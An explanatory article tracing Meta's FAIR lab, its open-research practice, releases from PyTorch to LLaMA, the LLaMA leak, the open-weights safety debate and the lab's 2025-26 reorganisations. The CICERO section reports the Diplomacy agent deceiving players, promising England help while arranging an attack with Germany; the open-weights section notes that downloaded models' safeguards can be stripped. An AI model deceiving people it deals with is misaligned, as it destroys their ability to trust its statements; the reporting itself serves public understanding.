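# Meta's FAIR lab: open research, open weights and Yann LeCun's scepticism about AI risk

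## What was FAIR, and how did it practise open research?

FAIR is the artificial intelligence laboratory that Facebook, now Meta, founded in 2013. Its name first stood for Facebook AI Research and later for Fundamental AI Research. Its first director was Yann LeCun, a French-born computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in 2019 for his work on neural networks. Under him, the lab published nearly all its work and gave away most of its code. Outside the field, people know FAIR mainly for LLaMA, a language model whose weights leaked in 2023, and for LeCun's public rejection of the idea that AI threatens human survival. Since June 2025, FAIR has been part of a larger division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

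A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program that learns from examples, trained to predict the next piece of text. The Conversation compares the training to a repeated word-guessing game. A network that guesses well enough can write, answer questions and act through text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has the weights can run and change the model without asking its maker. A model has open weights if anyone may download them. Open source is a stricter standard, because the licence must let anyone use, study, change and share the model for any purpose. Companies often write "open source" when they mean open weights, and Meta has done so for years. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

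### A company lab with professors in it

Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, told Fortune (2020) that the company had long avoided research with no direct tie to a product, and that setting up FAIR was "a big change". LeCun, a professor at New York University (NYU), was not looking for a job. In an interview there with the reporter ML Ball, he recalled that Facebook first called him and his colleague Yoshua Bengio for advice on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He told Schroepfer, and then Mark Zuckerberg, that he would not leave NYU or New York, and suggested other people. They eventually accepted both conditions, and the new office was up the street from his department.

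LeCun announced the lab on 9 December 2013 in a Facebook post that ended with a call for applicants. Drobnis (2013), in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduced the post for other computer scientists. Zuckerberg had gone to NeurIPS, the field's main annual conference, where he held a small reception for leading researchers the night before the announcement and, according to The Conversation, spent the rest of his time recruiting. LeCun co-founded the lab with Rob Fergus, another NYU professor, and the engineer Serkan Piantino.

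Joint posts at FAIR and universities shaped the lab. LeCun continued to teach and supervise students, and Joelle Pineau, who joined in 2017 to run the Montreal lab, remained a professor at McGill University. William Falcon, who did some of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019, told Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*, that researchers there did a professor's work with far more computing power and much better pay. Researchers who also work at a university have a practical reason to publish, since their students need papers to graduate.

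FAIR began with teams in New York, London and Menlo Park, California, and opened in Paris in 2015. LeCun said in TNW's *How Facebook’s Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020) that the original plan was to put the first European lab in London, where its rival DeepMind was already hiring. Facebook chose Paris instead because, he said, "continental Europe was completely open". By the end of 2018 the lab also had people in Montreal, Tel Aviv, Seattle and Pittsburgh.

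LeCun ran FAIR until 2018, then gave up management and became the company's chief AI scientist. Jérôme Pesenti took over, running both research and applied AI, and left in 2022. Pineau, already a managing director, became head of the whole lab in 2023, according to Fortune (2025). In between, Meta had moved FAIR into its virtual-reality division, the first of several reorganisations.

### Publication by default

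FAIR published its research by default, whereas researchers at most companies need a reason to publish. On the lab's fifth anniversary, Facebook said it published "early and often" and released code, data sets and tools where possible. Speed also mattered. LeCun told TNW that FAIR posted its 2014 paper on memory networks, which let a program store facts and look them up later, and that DeepMind posted a very similar idea three days afterwards to avoid losing all the credit.

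Meta's openness had limits. Pineau explained in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Connections Through Open Research* that the company often opened its research models but not necessarily the ones running in its products, because opening those would invite attacks. Meta did not always release its training data either. In 2018 Facebook engineers trained an image-recognition network on 3.5 billion public images, using the hashtags as labels. They published the method and results but not the images, so outsiders could not repeat the work.

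Researchers across AI worried that published results could not be repeated. Pineau's university group had shown in 2017 that the same learning algorithm could look good or bad depending on the random numbers it started from. As reproducibility chair of NeurIPS in 2019, she introduced a checklist that authors had to fill in when they submitted a paper. They had to say whether they had stated their assumptions, described their data, reported how many times they ran each experiment and how much the results varied, named the hardware and linked to the code. This made openness part of researchers' routine work well beyond Meta. The share of accepted papers that came with code rose from about half in 2018 to nearly three quarters in 2019, though the checklist can't be credited with the whole rise, because the conference also began asking authors for code that year.

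LeCun gave two reasons for Facebook, an advertising company, to pay for open research. The first was hiring. Scientists care about their influence on other scientists, he told TNW, and the best of them will not join a lab where "you can't talk about what you do". The second was that Facebook lacked the science for what it wanted to build, so faster progress by everybody mattered much more than a lead of a few months over Google. Pineau added that people take more care over their data and tests when they know outsiders will inspect them.

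LeCun also answered the worry that open research would help rivals. He argued that a technique's value to Facebook is multiplied by the company's ability to put it in front of its users, which no competitor can copy. Pineau said much the same when she denied that the company's strength came from any "secret sauce" in its AI. This reasoning is sound as long as AI is one part of a social network, but it is much weaker if people start coming for the model itself.

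FAIR's research brought Facebook commercial gains, only some of which depended on openness. Facebook credited FAIR's neural translation system with an average 11 per cent improvement in accuracy, and its vision research with software that describes photos to blind users and detects objectionable content. A secretive lab could have delivered those too, but it could not have drawn on the free labour and goodwill of outsiders. NVIDIA, for instance, built FAISS, FAIR's tool for finding similar items among billions, into its own software library.

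### What the lab made

PyTorch is the clearest example of Meta benefiting from openness. It is a software library for building neural networks that runs the arithmetic on graphics processors and automatically works out how each weight should change to reduce the network's error. A few FAIR researchers wrote it on top of an older open-source library, Torch, and announced it at the start of 2017. Within two years it was the second-fastest-growing open-source project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. In September 2022 Meta handed control of it to a new PyTorch Foundation under the non-profit Linux Foundation, with competitors such as Google and Microsoft on the governing board. Meta no longer owned PyTorch, but because most of the field now used it, Meta could hire people who already knew how to work with it.

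Other releases covered very different subjects. Segment Anything (2023) outlines any object in a photograph after a single click, and it was released with more than a billion such outlines for others to train on. No Language Left Behind (2022) translates among 200 languages, many of which have little text online. The ESM models treat proteins as a kind of text. By learning to fill in missing amino acids, the links in a protein's chain, they pick up enough about structure to predict the shape the chain folds into. In late 2022 the team published a free atlas of more than 600 million predicted shapes. Lauter (2025) still included drug discovery as a heading when presenting the lab's work to a medical audience in *Enabling Scientific Breakthroughs with Open Source AI Releases*. The licences also varied. PyTorch, Segment Anything and ESM meet the stricter standard of open source, while the translation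 models have only open weights because Meta licensed them for non-commercial use only.

FAIR's safety research dealt mostly with harms that people could already measure. Emily Dinan and colleagues built tests that put increasingly sensitive prompts to a chatbot and count its unsafe replies. Dynabench (2020) replaced fixed tests with questions that people write to try to make current models fail, so the test gets harder as the models improve. Stable Signature (2023) alters the last stage of an image generator so that every picture carries an invisible watermark, and AudioSeal (2024) watermarks artificial speech and can show which part of a recording is fake. Both protect less when people can download the generator, because they can retrain it or skip the watermarking step. In Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024), researchers had Llama 2 grade its own answers and learn from the grades over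 three rounds, on the theory that superhuman systems will need better feedback than humans can give. The answers improved, but nothing in this method catches mistakes that the model makes both as writer and as judge, so it only loosely counts as safety research. Pineau told MIT Sloan Management Review that she spent little time on existential scenarios, which she found too abstract to study rigorously, and preferred risks she could quantify.

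### Four releases of 2022

Between May and November 2022 Meta's researchers released four language systems. Each put the lab's case for openness to a different test.

OPT-175B came first, on 3 May. Meta deliberately copied GPT-3, which OpenAI sold access to without releasing the weights. The "175B" refers to the model's 175 billion weights. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry had to apply for the full model. Meta explained in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) that the full model's licence ruled out commercial use. The largest model did not have open weights in the sense given above, because Meta decided who got them.

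The logbook was unusual because it recorded the training run day by day, including the failures that papers normally leave out. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they trained the model on 992 graphics processors for about two months. Hardware faults forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. At times the error rose sharply instead of falling, so the team went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with smaller adjustments to the weights. Lockwood, an outsider, used the log to calculate that the job was running for only 51.7 to 58.9 per cent of the time. Sameer Singh, a language-model researcher quoted in UC Irvine's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI*, thought the notes might prove more useful than the model.

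He may well have been right, because the model had many flaws. It roughly matched GPT-3 on ten standard language tasks, but it produced toxic text more readily than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the unmoderated social media posts in its training data were the cause. On Dinan's tests, it scored 0.567 for unsafe replies to unsafe prompts, against 0.250 for BlenderBot 1, an older chatbot trained on curated conversations. The team left out the known remedies because it aimed to replicate GPT-3, and it called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". The team listed these defects itself, so it's hard to accuse it of hiding them. A fairer complaint, which BINUS University's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI* (2022) reports, was that few researchers would benefit. Running the model took 16 high-end processors, a tiny fraction of what training needed but still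 more than many university groups had.

In August Meta followed with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot built on OPT-175B that could search the internet and remember earlier conversations. Meta opened a demo to adults in the United States, released the two smaller versions for download and kept the largest for researchers who applied. Within days users were posting answers in which Donald Trump was still president, or in which it was "not implausible" that Jewish people controlled the economy. Others got the bot to insult Zuckerberg. Pineau replied that the offensive answers were painful to see but that public demos were the way to find such faults, and reported that users had flagged 0.11 per cent of the bot's responses as inappropriate. That percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because only some users gave feedback and people do not flag falsehoods they believe. Meta had at least warned users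 beforehand that the bot might say untrue or offensive things, and it kept the demo up.

Galactica, which Meta released on 15 November as a model for science, went much worse. Meta had trained it on 48 million papers and other scientific texts, and anyone could try the demo or download the weights. LeCun tweeted that it would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". Many of the papers it generated were fluent nonsense. In a thread reproduced by Silicon Republic, Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warned that such text would slip into real submissions and be "realistic but wrong or biased". The filters also drew criticism. The computer scientist Willie Agnew told Vice that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing.

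Meta took the Galactica demo down on 17 November, its third day. Its official statement thanked the community for its feedback and said the models were still available to researchers. LeCun was less gracious: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" The withdrawal made little sense as a safety measure, because it removed the version that curious people and journalists used, while anyone set on mass-producing fake papers could still do so with the downloaded weights. Two weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which also stated falsehoods confidently, and which drew an estimated 100 million users in two months. OpenAI had admitted this weakness in its launch announcement, whereas LeCun had promised relevant references. Pineau later told VentureBeat that there were "a lot of good lessons learned". LeCun has said that researchers had to fill in a form to get LLaMA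 because of the reaction to Galactica.

CICERO, which Meta announced on 22 November, raised a different problem. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of pre-First World War Europe. Players negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once, and they can break their promises. Meta called CICERO the first AI to reach human-level performance at the game.

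CICERO had two main parts, a planner and a language model. The planner predicted what every player would do, given the board and the conversations so far, and looked for good moves in response that stayed close to how humans play. The moves planned for CICERO, and the moves it would try to get from the other player, then went to the language model, which was trained on about 40,000 online games with their messages. The language model wrote a message to fit those moves, and filters removed drafts that were nonsensical or gave away too much. In 40 anonymous online games, CICERO's average score was 25.8 per cent, more than double the 12.4 per cent average of its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. Meta published the code, the weights and records of play.

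CICERO's developers described it as largely honest and helpful to other players. They had trained it on a selection of truthful messages, and each message it sent was supposed to reflect what its planner intended at that moment. Peter Park and colleagues reviewed the published games in *AI Deception* (2023) and disagreed. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then assured England that it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed this.

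The disagreement is partly about what honesty requires. CICERO's planner recalculated its moves throughout the game and gave no special weight to earlier promises, so CICERO could send an ally a message that matched its current plan and still betray that ally an hour later. A later change of plan does not explain the North Sea game, because CICERO made its deal with Germany before it reassured England. On that evidence, Park and colleagues have the stronger argument. Training on truthful messages made CICERO less likely to lie but did not rule out lying, in a game that rewards it. They could make their case only because Meta had published the games. Meta answered that CICERO was purely a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy, and that the company had no plans to use the work in its products.

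## How did LLaMA's weights get out, and does releasing weights make AI safer?

Few of the researchers who could get OPT-175B had the hardware to run it. LLaMA, which Meta announced on 24 February 2023, was small enough to solve that problem. Its small size also let a great many people use the weights when they leaked.

### A smaller model and more text

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind worked out the best way to use a fixed amount of computing for training. They recommended smaller models and more text than was then usual, for example 10 billion weights and 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Touvron, Lavril and colleagues objected in *LLaMA* (2023) that this advice leaves out the cost of running a model, which is incurred with every use and is higher for bigger models. If many people are going to use a model, it is therefore cheaper overall to keep it small and train it long past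 the recommended point. The team found that a model with 7 billion weights was still improving after a trillion tokens.

Meta trained four LLaMA models, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. The two smaller ones were trained on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, so the smallest had roughly 150 training tokens per weight. The largest took about three weeks to train on 2,048 graphics processors. Two thirds of the text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Meta described all the text as publicly available, but one source, Books3, was a collection of pirated books.

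The 13-billion-weight LLaMA model beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on most tests, and it could run on a single graphics processor. Touvron and colleagues compare the two on seven tests of common sense. LLaMA scored higher on five, by as much as 78.1 to 60.5 on a set of yes-or-no questions, and narrowly lower on the other two. GPT-3 was nearly three years old by then, so this did not put LLaMA ahead of the field, but the 65-billion-weight model was competitive with the best that Google and DeepMind had described. Two of the fourteen authors, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, soon left to help found the French company Mistral.

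### The leak and the letter

Meta published the code for running LLaMA but licensed the weights only for non-commercial research. As with OPT-175B, researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. Within about a week, the full set was on the anonymous message board 4chan and on BitTorrent, according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*. Meta had sent out complete copies, so any recipient could leak them without breaking into anything. BitTorrent users pass files directly to one another, so there was no central copy to delete. Meta got some links taken down and continued to approve researchers.

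By mid-March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. A Stanford group then turned the same model into Alpaca, a chatbot that followed instructions, for less than $600. They paid OpenAI under $500 to have one of its models write 52,000 example instructions and answers, and spent under $100 on the computing to train LLaMA on them. Alpaca did not depend on the leak, since the licence was meant for academics. But Stanford published its method, so anyone with the leaked weights could follow it.

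Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, complained to Zuckerberg in a letter of 6 June 2023. They called the leak regrettable but predictable, and thought Meta must have foreseen it. Their nine questions included whether Meta had assessed the risk of the weights spreading, how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own computers instead. They also asked whether Meta had any policy on when a model should stay private, and whether it had trained LLaMA on its users' data.

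The senators had also tested LLaMA by asking it and ChatGPT to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money. ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. That comparison was a little unfair, since Meta had released LLaMA as a base model for research, without the training that teaches a chatbot to refuse. The senators also wrote that Stanford had taken Alpaca's demo down over incorrect and troubling answers, but the article they cited gave rising costs as a reason too. Their main complaint holds up better, because Meta measured bias and toxicity in its paper but hardly discussed what would happen if the weights got out.

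VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to "an open science-based approach to ...". Six weeks later, Meta released Llama 2, which most businesses could download and use for free. Meta said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) that open models benefit everyone and "not just a handful of big companies". Llama 2 received more than 150,000 download requests within a week.

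Meta (2023) also published a statement of support with about a hundred signatories, who argued that openness brings "visibility, scrutiny and trust". Some were academics, many of them from Africa, Latin America and India, but much of the list was investors and executives. Seven worked at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and others were managers at NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which sell the chips that run such models. The list is therefore better evidence of who expected to benefit than of whether open weights are safe. The statement was also narrower than the publicity around it, since the signatories endorsed opening "today's Llama models" and made no promise about stronger ones.

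Meta called Llama 2 open source, but the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of the term, disagreed. Under that definition, a licence may not discriminate against any person, group or field of use. Llama 2's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Robison described this clause in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (2023) as a way to freeze out competitors. The licence also banned certain uses. Most of those bans are sensible, but a licence that bans any use does not meet the definition. Meta also withheld the training code and data, so only Llama's weights are open.

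### Why open weights might make AI safer

The first argument is that releasing weights lets outsiders scrutinise a model. They can study what happens inside it, not just its answers, and check whether the developer's claims about it are true. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that closed models also hinder research in other ways. Companies retire them, so nobody can repeat an experiment, and safety filters can block studies of the behaviour they suppress.

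Defenders can adapt an open model to their own systems and run it without sending sensitive data to anyone. More people can also find and fix its faults, as they do with open-source software, but this part of the argument is weaker than it sounds. A programmer who finds a bug in software can usually point to the faulty line, but nobody can locate a model's flaw by reading its billions of weights. Fixes also reach users more slowly, because the owner of a closed model can correct it for everyone at once, while a corrected open model helps only those who download it.

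Open weights also keep control from concentrating. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will and won't do for millions of people, whereas open weights let others make different choices. They also let others build more varied products, so one hidden flaw is less likely to make them all fail at once, as nearly happened when researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in most of the world's processors. I think these benefits are limited, though. Few organisations can afford to train a large model, so open weights spread the use of AI much more widely than its creation. And if thousands of products are built on the same free model, they share its flaws.

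The case against releasing weights starts from the fact that a company can always open a closed model later but can never undo a release, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Websites can delete their copies, which puts off casual users, but determined people will have kept theirs. The developer also can't see what people do with the model, so it can't spot abuse, cut off an abuser or help investigators afterwards. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can remove the model's safeguards, and no current method reliably prevents this, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

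### Testing what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues tried to make the debate over releasing weights more precise by asking about marginal risk, the harm people could do with a released model beyond what they could already do with existing tools. They proposed a six-step test and tried it on one kind of cyberattack, the automated search for software flaws.

1. Identify the threat. Attackers, from lone hackers to governments, could use a model to find flaws they can exploit.
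2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations use several layers of protection, run the same search tools on their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used one for this. Nor was it clear that the owner of a closed model would catch them, since a search for flaws looks much the same whether the searcher wants to fix them or exploit them.
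5. Ask how easily defences could improve. Researchers had already used language models to extend automated testing, and Google was using them to explain malicious files.
6. State the assumptions. Defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

They judged the marginal risk to be low. For fake sexual images of real people, however, they found a considerable added risk, with documented victims and no easy defence. They also found that six of seven earlier studies of the dangers of open models had skipped steps. Joelle Pineau of Meta and Stefano Maffulli, who led the Open Source Initiative, were among the 25 authors. The US government's telecommunications agency came to a similar view that year, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. The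 agency found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it wanted the government to be able to monitor them and act if models became more capable.

In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and NIST published their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). When asked to build a working attack from a known software flaw, K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the leading US models averaged 76.2, as Shen reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). In a long, multi-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the previous best open-weight model and 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed. The institutes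 concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies on its own once somebody directed it at them and gave it access to the network. Its safeguards did not hinder it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These results change the answer to the fourth step because they show that an open model can carry out much of an attack by itself, which nobody had shown in 2024. They don't prove that criminals have used K3. Closed models are better at such attacks, but their owners can watch for abuse and cut people off, however imperfectly, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy of K3.

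Moonshot responded by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October 2026 with a promise to release the weights by 4 November. Constantin reports the results of the company's own test, in which models exploit real software flaws, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). K3 had solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks. A version of the new model trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent, and the released model solved 81 per cent, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. They could not have removed all of the model's hacking ability, because it is K3 with much more training on top, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and K3 had already learned a good deal about hacking.

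The same figures show a problem with judging releases by their marginal risk. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had an open model that scored 85.7 per cent on Moonshot's test, so K3.1 Pro passes because it added almost no hacking ability to what anyone could already download. But the best score of a freely available model had risen from about a third to more than four fifths in a few months, and each company could say that its own release made little difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by Bengio, Clare and colleagues with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when each looks acceptable by itself.

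For models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of open weights may well outweigh the risks. They estimate that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at several months. Keeping a dangerous ability closed therefore delays its spread, perhaps long enough to repair a lot of software, but does not prevent it. Bengio and colleagues also report that filtering the training data can resist later tampering about ten times better than defences added after training, though the model may lose some useful skills. That makes Moonshot's approach promising, even if its first result was modest.

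Tse and colleagues come to a similar view, even though Z.AI, the company that co-wrote their framework, releases open-weight models itself. They want developers of open models to take precautions at a lower level of model ability than developers of closed ones, because open developers can't step in after release. They add, in favour of openness, that the largest open models now need so much computing power that mainly well-funded attackers could run or modify them. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights, more than 400 times as many as the LLaMA model that people were running on laptops in 2023.

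I think the evidence supports Meta's release of LLaMA better than it supports a general rule that releasing weights makes AI safer. LLaMA could write clumsy scam letters, but those were already common, and researchers learned a lot from the model. Releasing a model that can break into a company's network is harder to justify, because outside scrutiny of the model doesn't help the company whose network it breaks into.

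### LeCun's rule: regulate uses, not research

LeCun has long argued that governments should regulate how people use AI, not research and development. A company that used AI to diagnose patients, say, would have to meet medical standards whichever model it chose, while a laboratory would be free to build and publish models. In September 2023 he argued before the Senate Intelligence Committee that open models let more people find and correct faults, and that they stop a few companies from controlling the technology.

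His rule is attractive because the same model can help a student or a fraudster, and its developer can't know which it will be. Kapoor and colleagues likewise warn that developers of open models may find it impossible to comply with laws that hold them responsible for later uses. But regulating uses only works if somebody can see them. A hospital's use is easy enough to see, but a criminal running a downloaded model at home will not apply for approval, and the developer can't report him. The rule therefore works worst for open-weight releases, the kind LeCun most wants to protect.

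This became a practical dispute in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more computing power than any open model had at the time. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care and the model then helped cause a disaster, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. LeCun campaigned against the bill, arguing that no company would publish its models if it were held responsible for what strangers did with them, and that the bill rested on imaginary dangers.

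Wiener had already answered part of the objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's own control. The liability was harder to fix. A developer would still have had to consider what others might do with cheaply modified versions of its model. That is a heavy burden for open weights because the risk is real, and LeCun's alternative leaves that risk with the victims. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, which is close to LeCun's view. He also objected that it might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous, a concern close to the opposite of LeCun's view.

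LeCun also saw self-interest in AI companies' warnings about their own products. In October 2023 he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that protect a company from its competitors. He argued that if they frightened politicians into banning open models, a handful of companies would end up controlling AI. His suspicion had some basis, since Altman had told Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee in May 2023 that he supported a new agency to regulate AI, and large companies can cope with a regulator far more easily than new companies can.

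Regulatory capture is a poor general explanation for warnings about AI risk. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, gave the same warnings without a leading AI company to protect, and Hinton had left Google partly so that he could speak freely. Both supported SB 1047. OpenAI and Google, which should have welcomed the bill if they wanted capture, opposed it, and Anthropic gave it only cautious support after asking for changes. Meta also had an interest, since it gained from any law that left open models alone, but none of these motives settles whether the danger is real.

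This accusation continued after SB 1047 failed. In November 2026 Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading laboratories and let the government block risky training. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Rules that only rich companies can afford do protect those companies, whatever their purpose. Lawmakers can largely avoid that by exempting smaller developers, as SB 1047 did with its cost threshold, although such an exemption would not have covered Meta.

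## What happened to FAIR and to Meta's openness from 2023 to 2026?

On 27 February 2023, three days after announcing LLaMA, Meta set up a product group for generative AI called GenAI. It brought together teams from across the company under Ahmad Al-Dahle and soon took over Llama from FAIR. Goldman dates the handover to after Llama 2, but the July 2023 Llama 2 paper already lists its researchers as members of GenAI.

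FAIR lost standing, and probably computing power, when it lost Llama. More than half of LLaMA's fourteen authors left Meta within six months, after a fight over computing resources with another research team, whose rival model the company later abandoned. In January 2024 Meta combined FAIR and GenAI, which a former FAIR leader described to Goldman as a "blow". Former employees also told her that FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams. Meta would neither confirm nor deny this, but it is easy to believe, because Meta trained its largest Llama model of 2024 on up to 16,000 processors at once, against 2,048 for the original, and FAIR no longer had a project that could justify using so many.

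Some people who had left did not think this was a mistake. William Falcon called FAIR's best years a "honeymoon period" and said the return to products was natural. Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer whose own team was laid off in 2022, said it would be great if FAIR disappeared. He thought companies that want fundamental research should give universities unconditional funding.

### Two teams that left

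Two LLaMA authors, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left Meta and founded Mistral in Paris in spring 2023 with Arthur Mensch of DeepMind. That September they released Mistral 7B, which beat the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on the company's own tests. Its licence allowed any use, so it was more open than Llama. In 2024 Mistral sold access to its best model, Mistral Large, without releasing the weights, but it released the weights of that model's successor in December 2025. By then investors valued the company at €11.7 billion.

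Meta cut the team behind ESM, FAIR's protein models, in spring 2023 during a wider round of layoffs. The team's leader, Alexander Rives, then founded EvolutionaryScale with several colleagues. The company raised $142 million and in 2024 announced ESM3, a model that can design new proteins. One protein it designed glows green like a jellyfish protein, although only 58 per cent of its sequence matches the nearest known fluorescent protein. EvolutionaryScale released the weights of the smallest version for non-commercial use and sold access to the larger ones. In November 2025 the company was taken over by Biohub, the research organisation that Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan fund through their philanthropy, and Rives became Biohub's head of science.

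Both teams became less open once they had to earn money from their models. At FAIR, advertising had paid for everything.

### The reorganisations of 2025

Pineau announced on 1 April 2025 that she would leave at the end of May. She told Goldman that the time was right for her personally and that Meta still strongly supported exploratory research. A former employee told Goldman that the lab had been "dying a slow death". LeCun insisted it was "more like a new beginning", because a separate product group left FAIR free to work on long-term problems. Both could be true, since a company can also more easily do without a lab that has no product to deliver.

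Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April. Researchers complained that the release was rushed and that the model lagged behind DeepSeek's. They also objected that Meta had entered a special version, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed chatbots. That version ranked second, while the one people could download ranked far lower. Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained the model on test questions. In January 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. FAIR had not led the work on Llama 4, but the reorganisation that followed affected it too.

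In May Rob Fergus, who had co-founded FAIR with LeCun, came back from Google DeepMind to run it. On 30 June Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people. He chose Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old chief executive of Scale AI, to lead MSL, and LeCun now reported to Wang. Meta had just paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepares training data.

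In August Wang divided MSL into four groups: TBD Lab for the main language models, FAIR for research, one for products and one for infrastructure. He told staff that Meta would try to build many of FAIR's ideas into TBD Lab's larger models. That gave FAIR's researchers a way to get their ideas tried on the biggest computers, but it also let TBD Lab decide which of those ideas mattered.

FAIR had published its research by default, but The Information reported in October that its papers now needed an extra internal review, and that LeCun had told people he might resign, partly because of it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that on 22 October Wang cut about 600 jobs in research, products and infrastructure, but none in TBD Lab. Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR, was among those laid off. Wang said smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. That doesn't explain why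 only the newest group was spared, or why Meta kept recruiting for it, though bureaucracy may have been a real problem.

LeCun confirmed on 19 November that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company. He thanked Zuckerberg and said Meta would be a partner. In later interviews he called Wang inexperienced and said closing FAIR's robotics group was a strategic mistake. He had long thought that LLMs would not lead to human-level intelligence, while Meta was spending billions on them, so he had reason to leave even without a new boss.

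### LeCun's new company

Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, is based in Paris and is trying to build world models, which learn to predict how the world will change, including in response to actions. LeCun wants systems that can understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, for uses such as robotics and industry.

LeCun is executive chairman and remains a professor at NYU. The chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who sold a company to Facebook, worked at FAIR and later founded Nabla, which makes AI software for doctors. Several other leaders also came from Meta, including Michael Rabbat, one of the first members of the Montreal lab.

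In March 2026 AMI Labs announced that it had raised $1.03 billion in a seed round, its first large investment. Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before the investment. LeBrun warned that turning the theory into products could take years, and promised to publish papers and much of the code. The plan is close to FAIR's original arrangement, except that AMI Labs has no advertising business to fund it. The investment shows that investors think LeCun might be right about world models, but it isn't evidence that he is right.

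### Who runs FAIR now?

In June 2026 Meta hired three of the founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that tests and protects AI systems, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). One was Dawn Song, a computer security professor at Berkeley, who became vice president of AI research at MSL. Her role as reported does not amount to running FAIR, although the title makes her sound like Pineau's successor and Chow (2026), in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*, called her Meta's research chief. Song said she was joining to help shape AI safety and security. She would report to Nat Friedman, the head of products, according to 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*.

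The arrangement lasted about four months. In October, Meta said it was letting go of the employees it had hired from the start-up, because of clashing work styles (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). It is unclear whether Song herself left.

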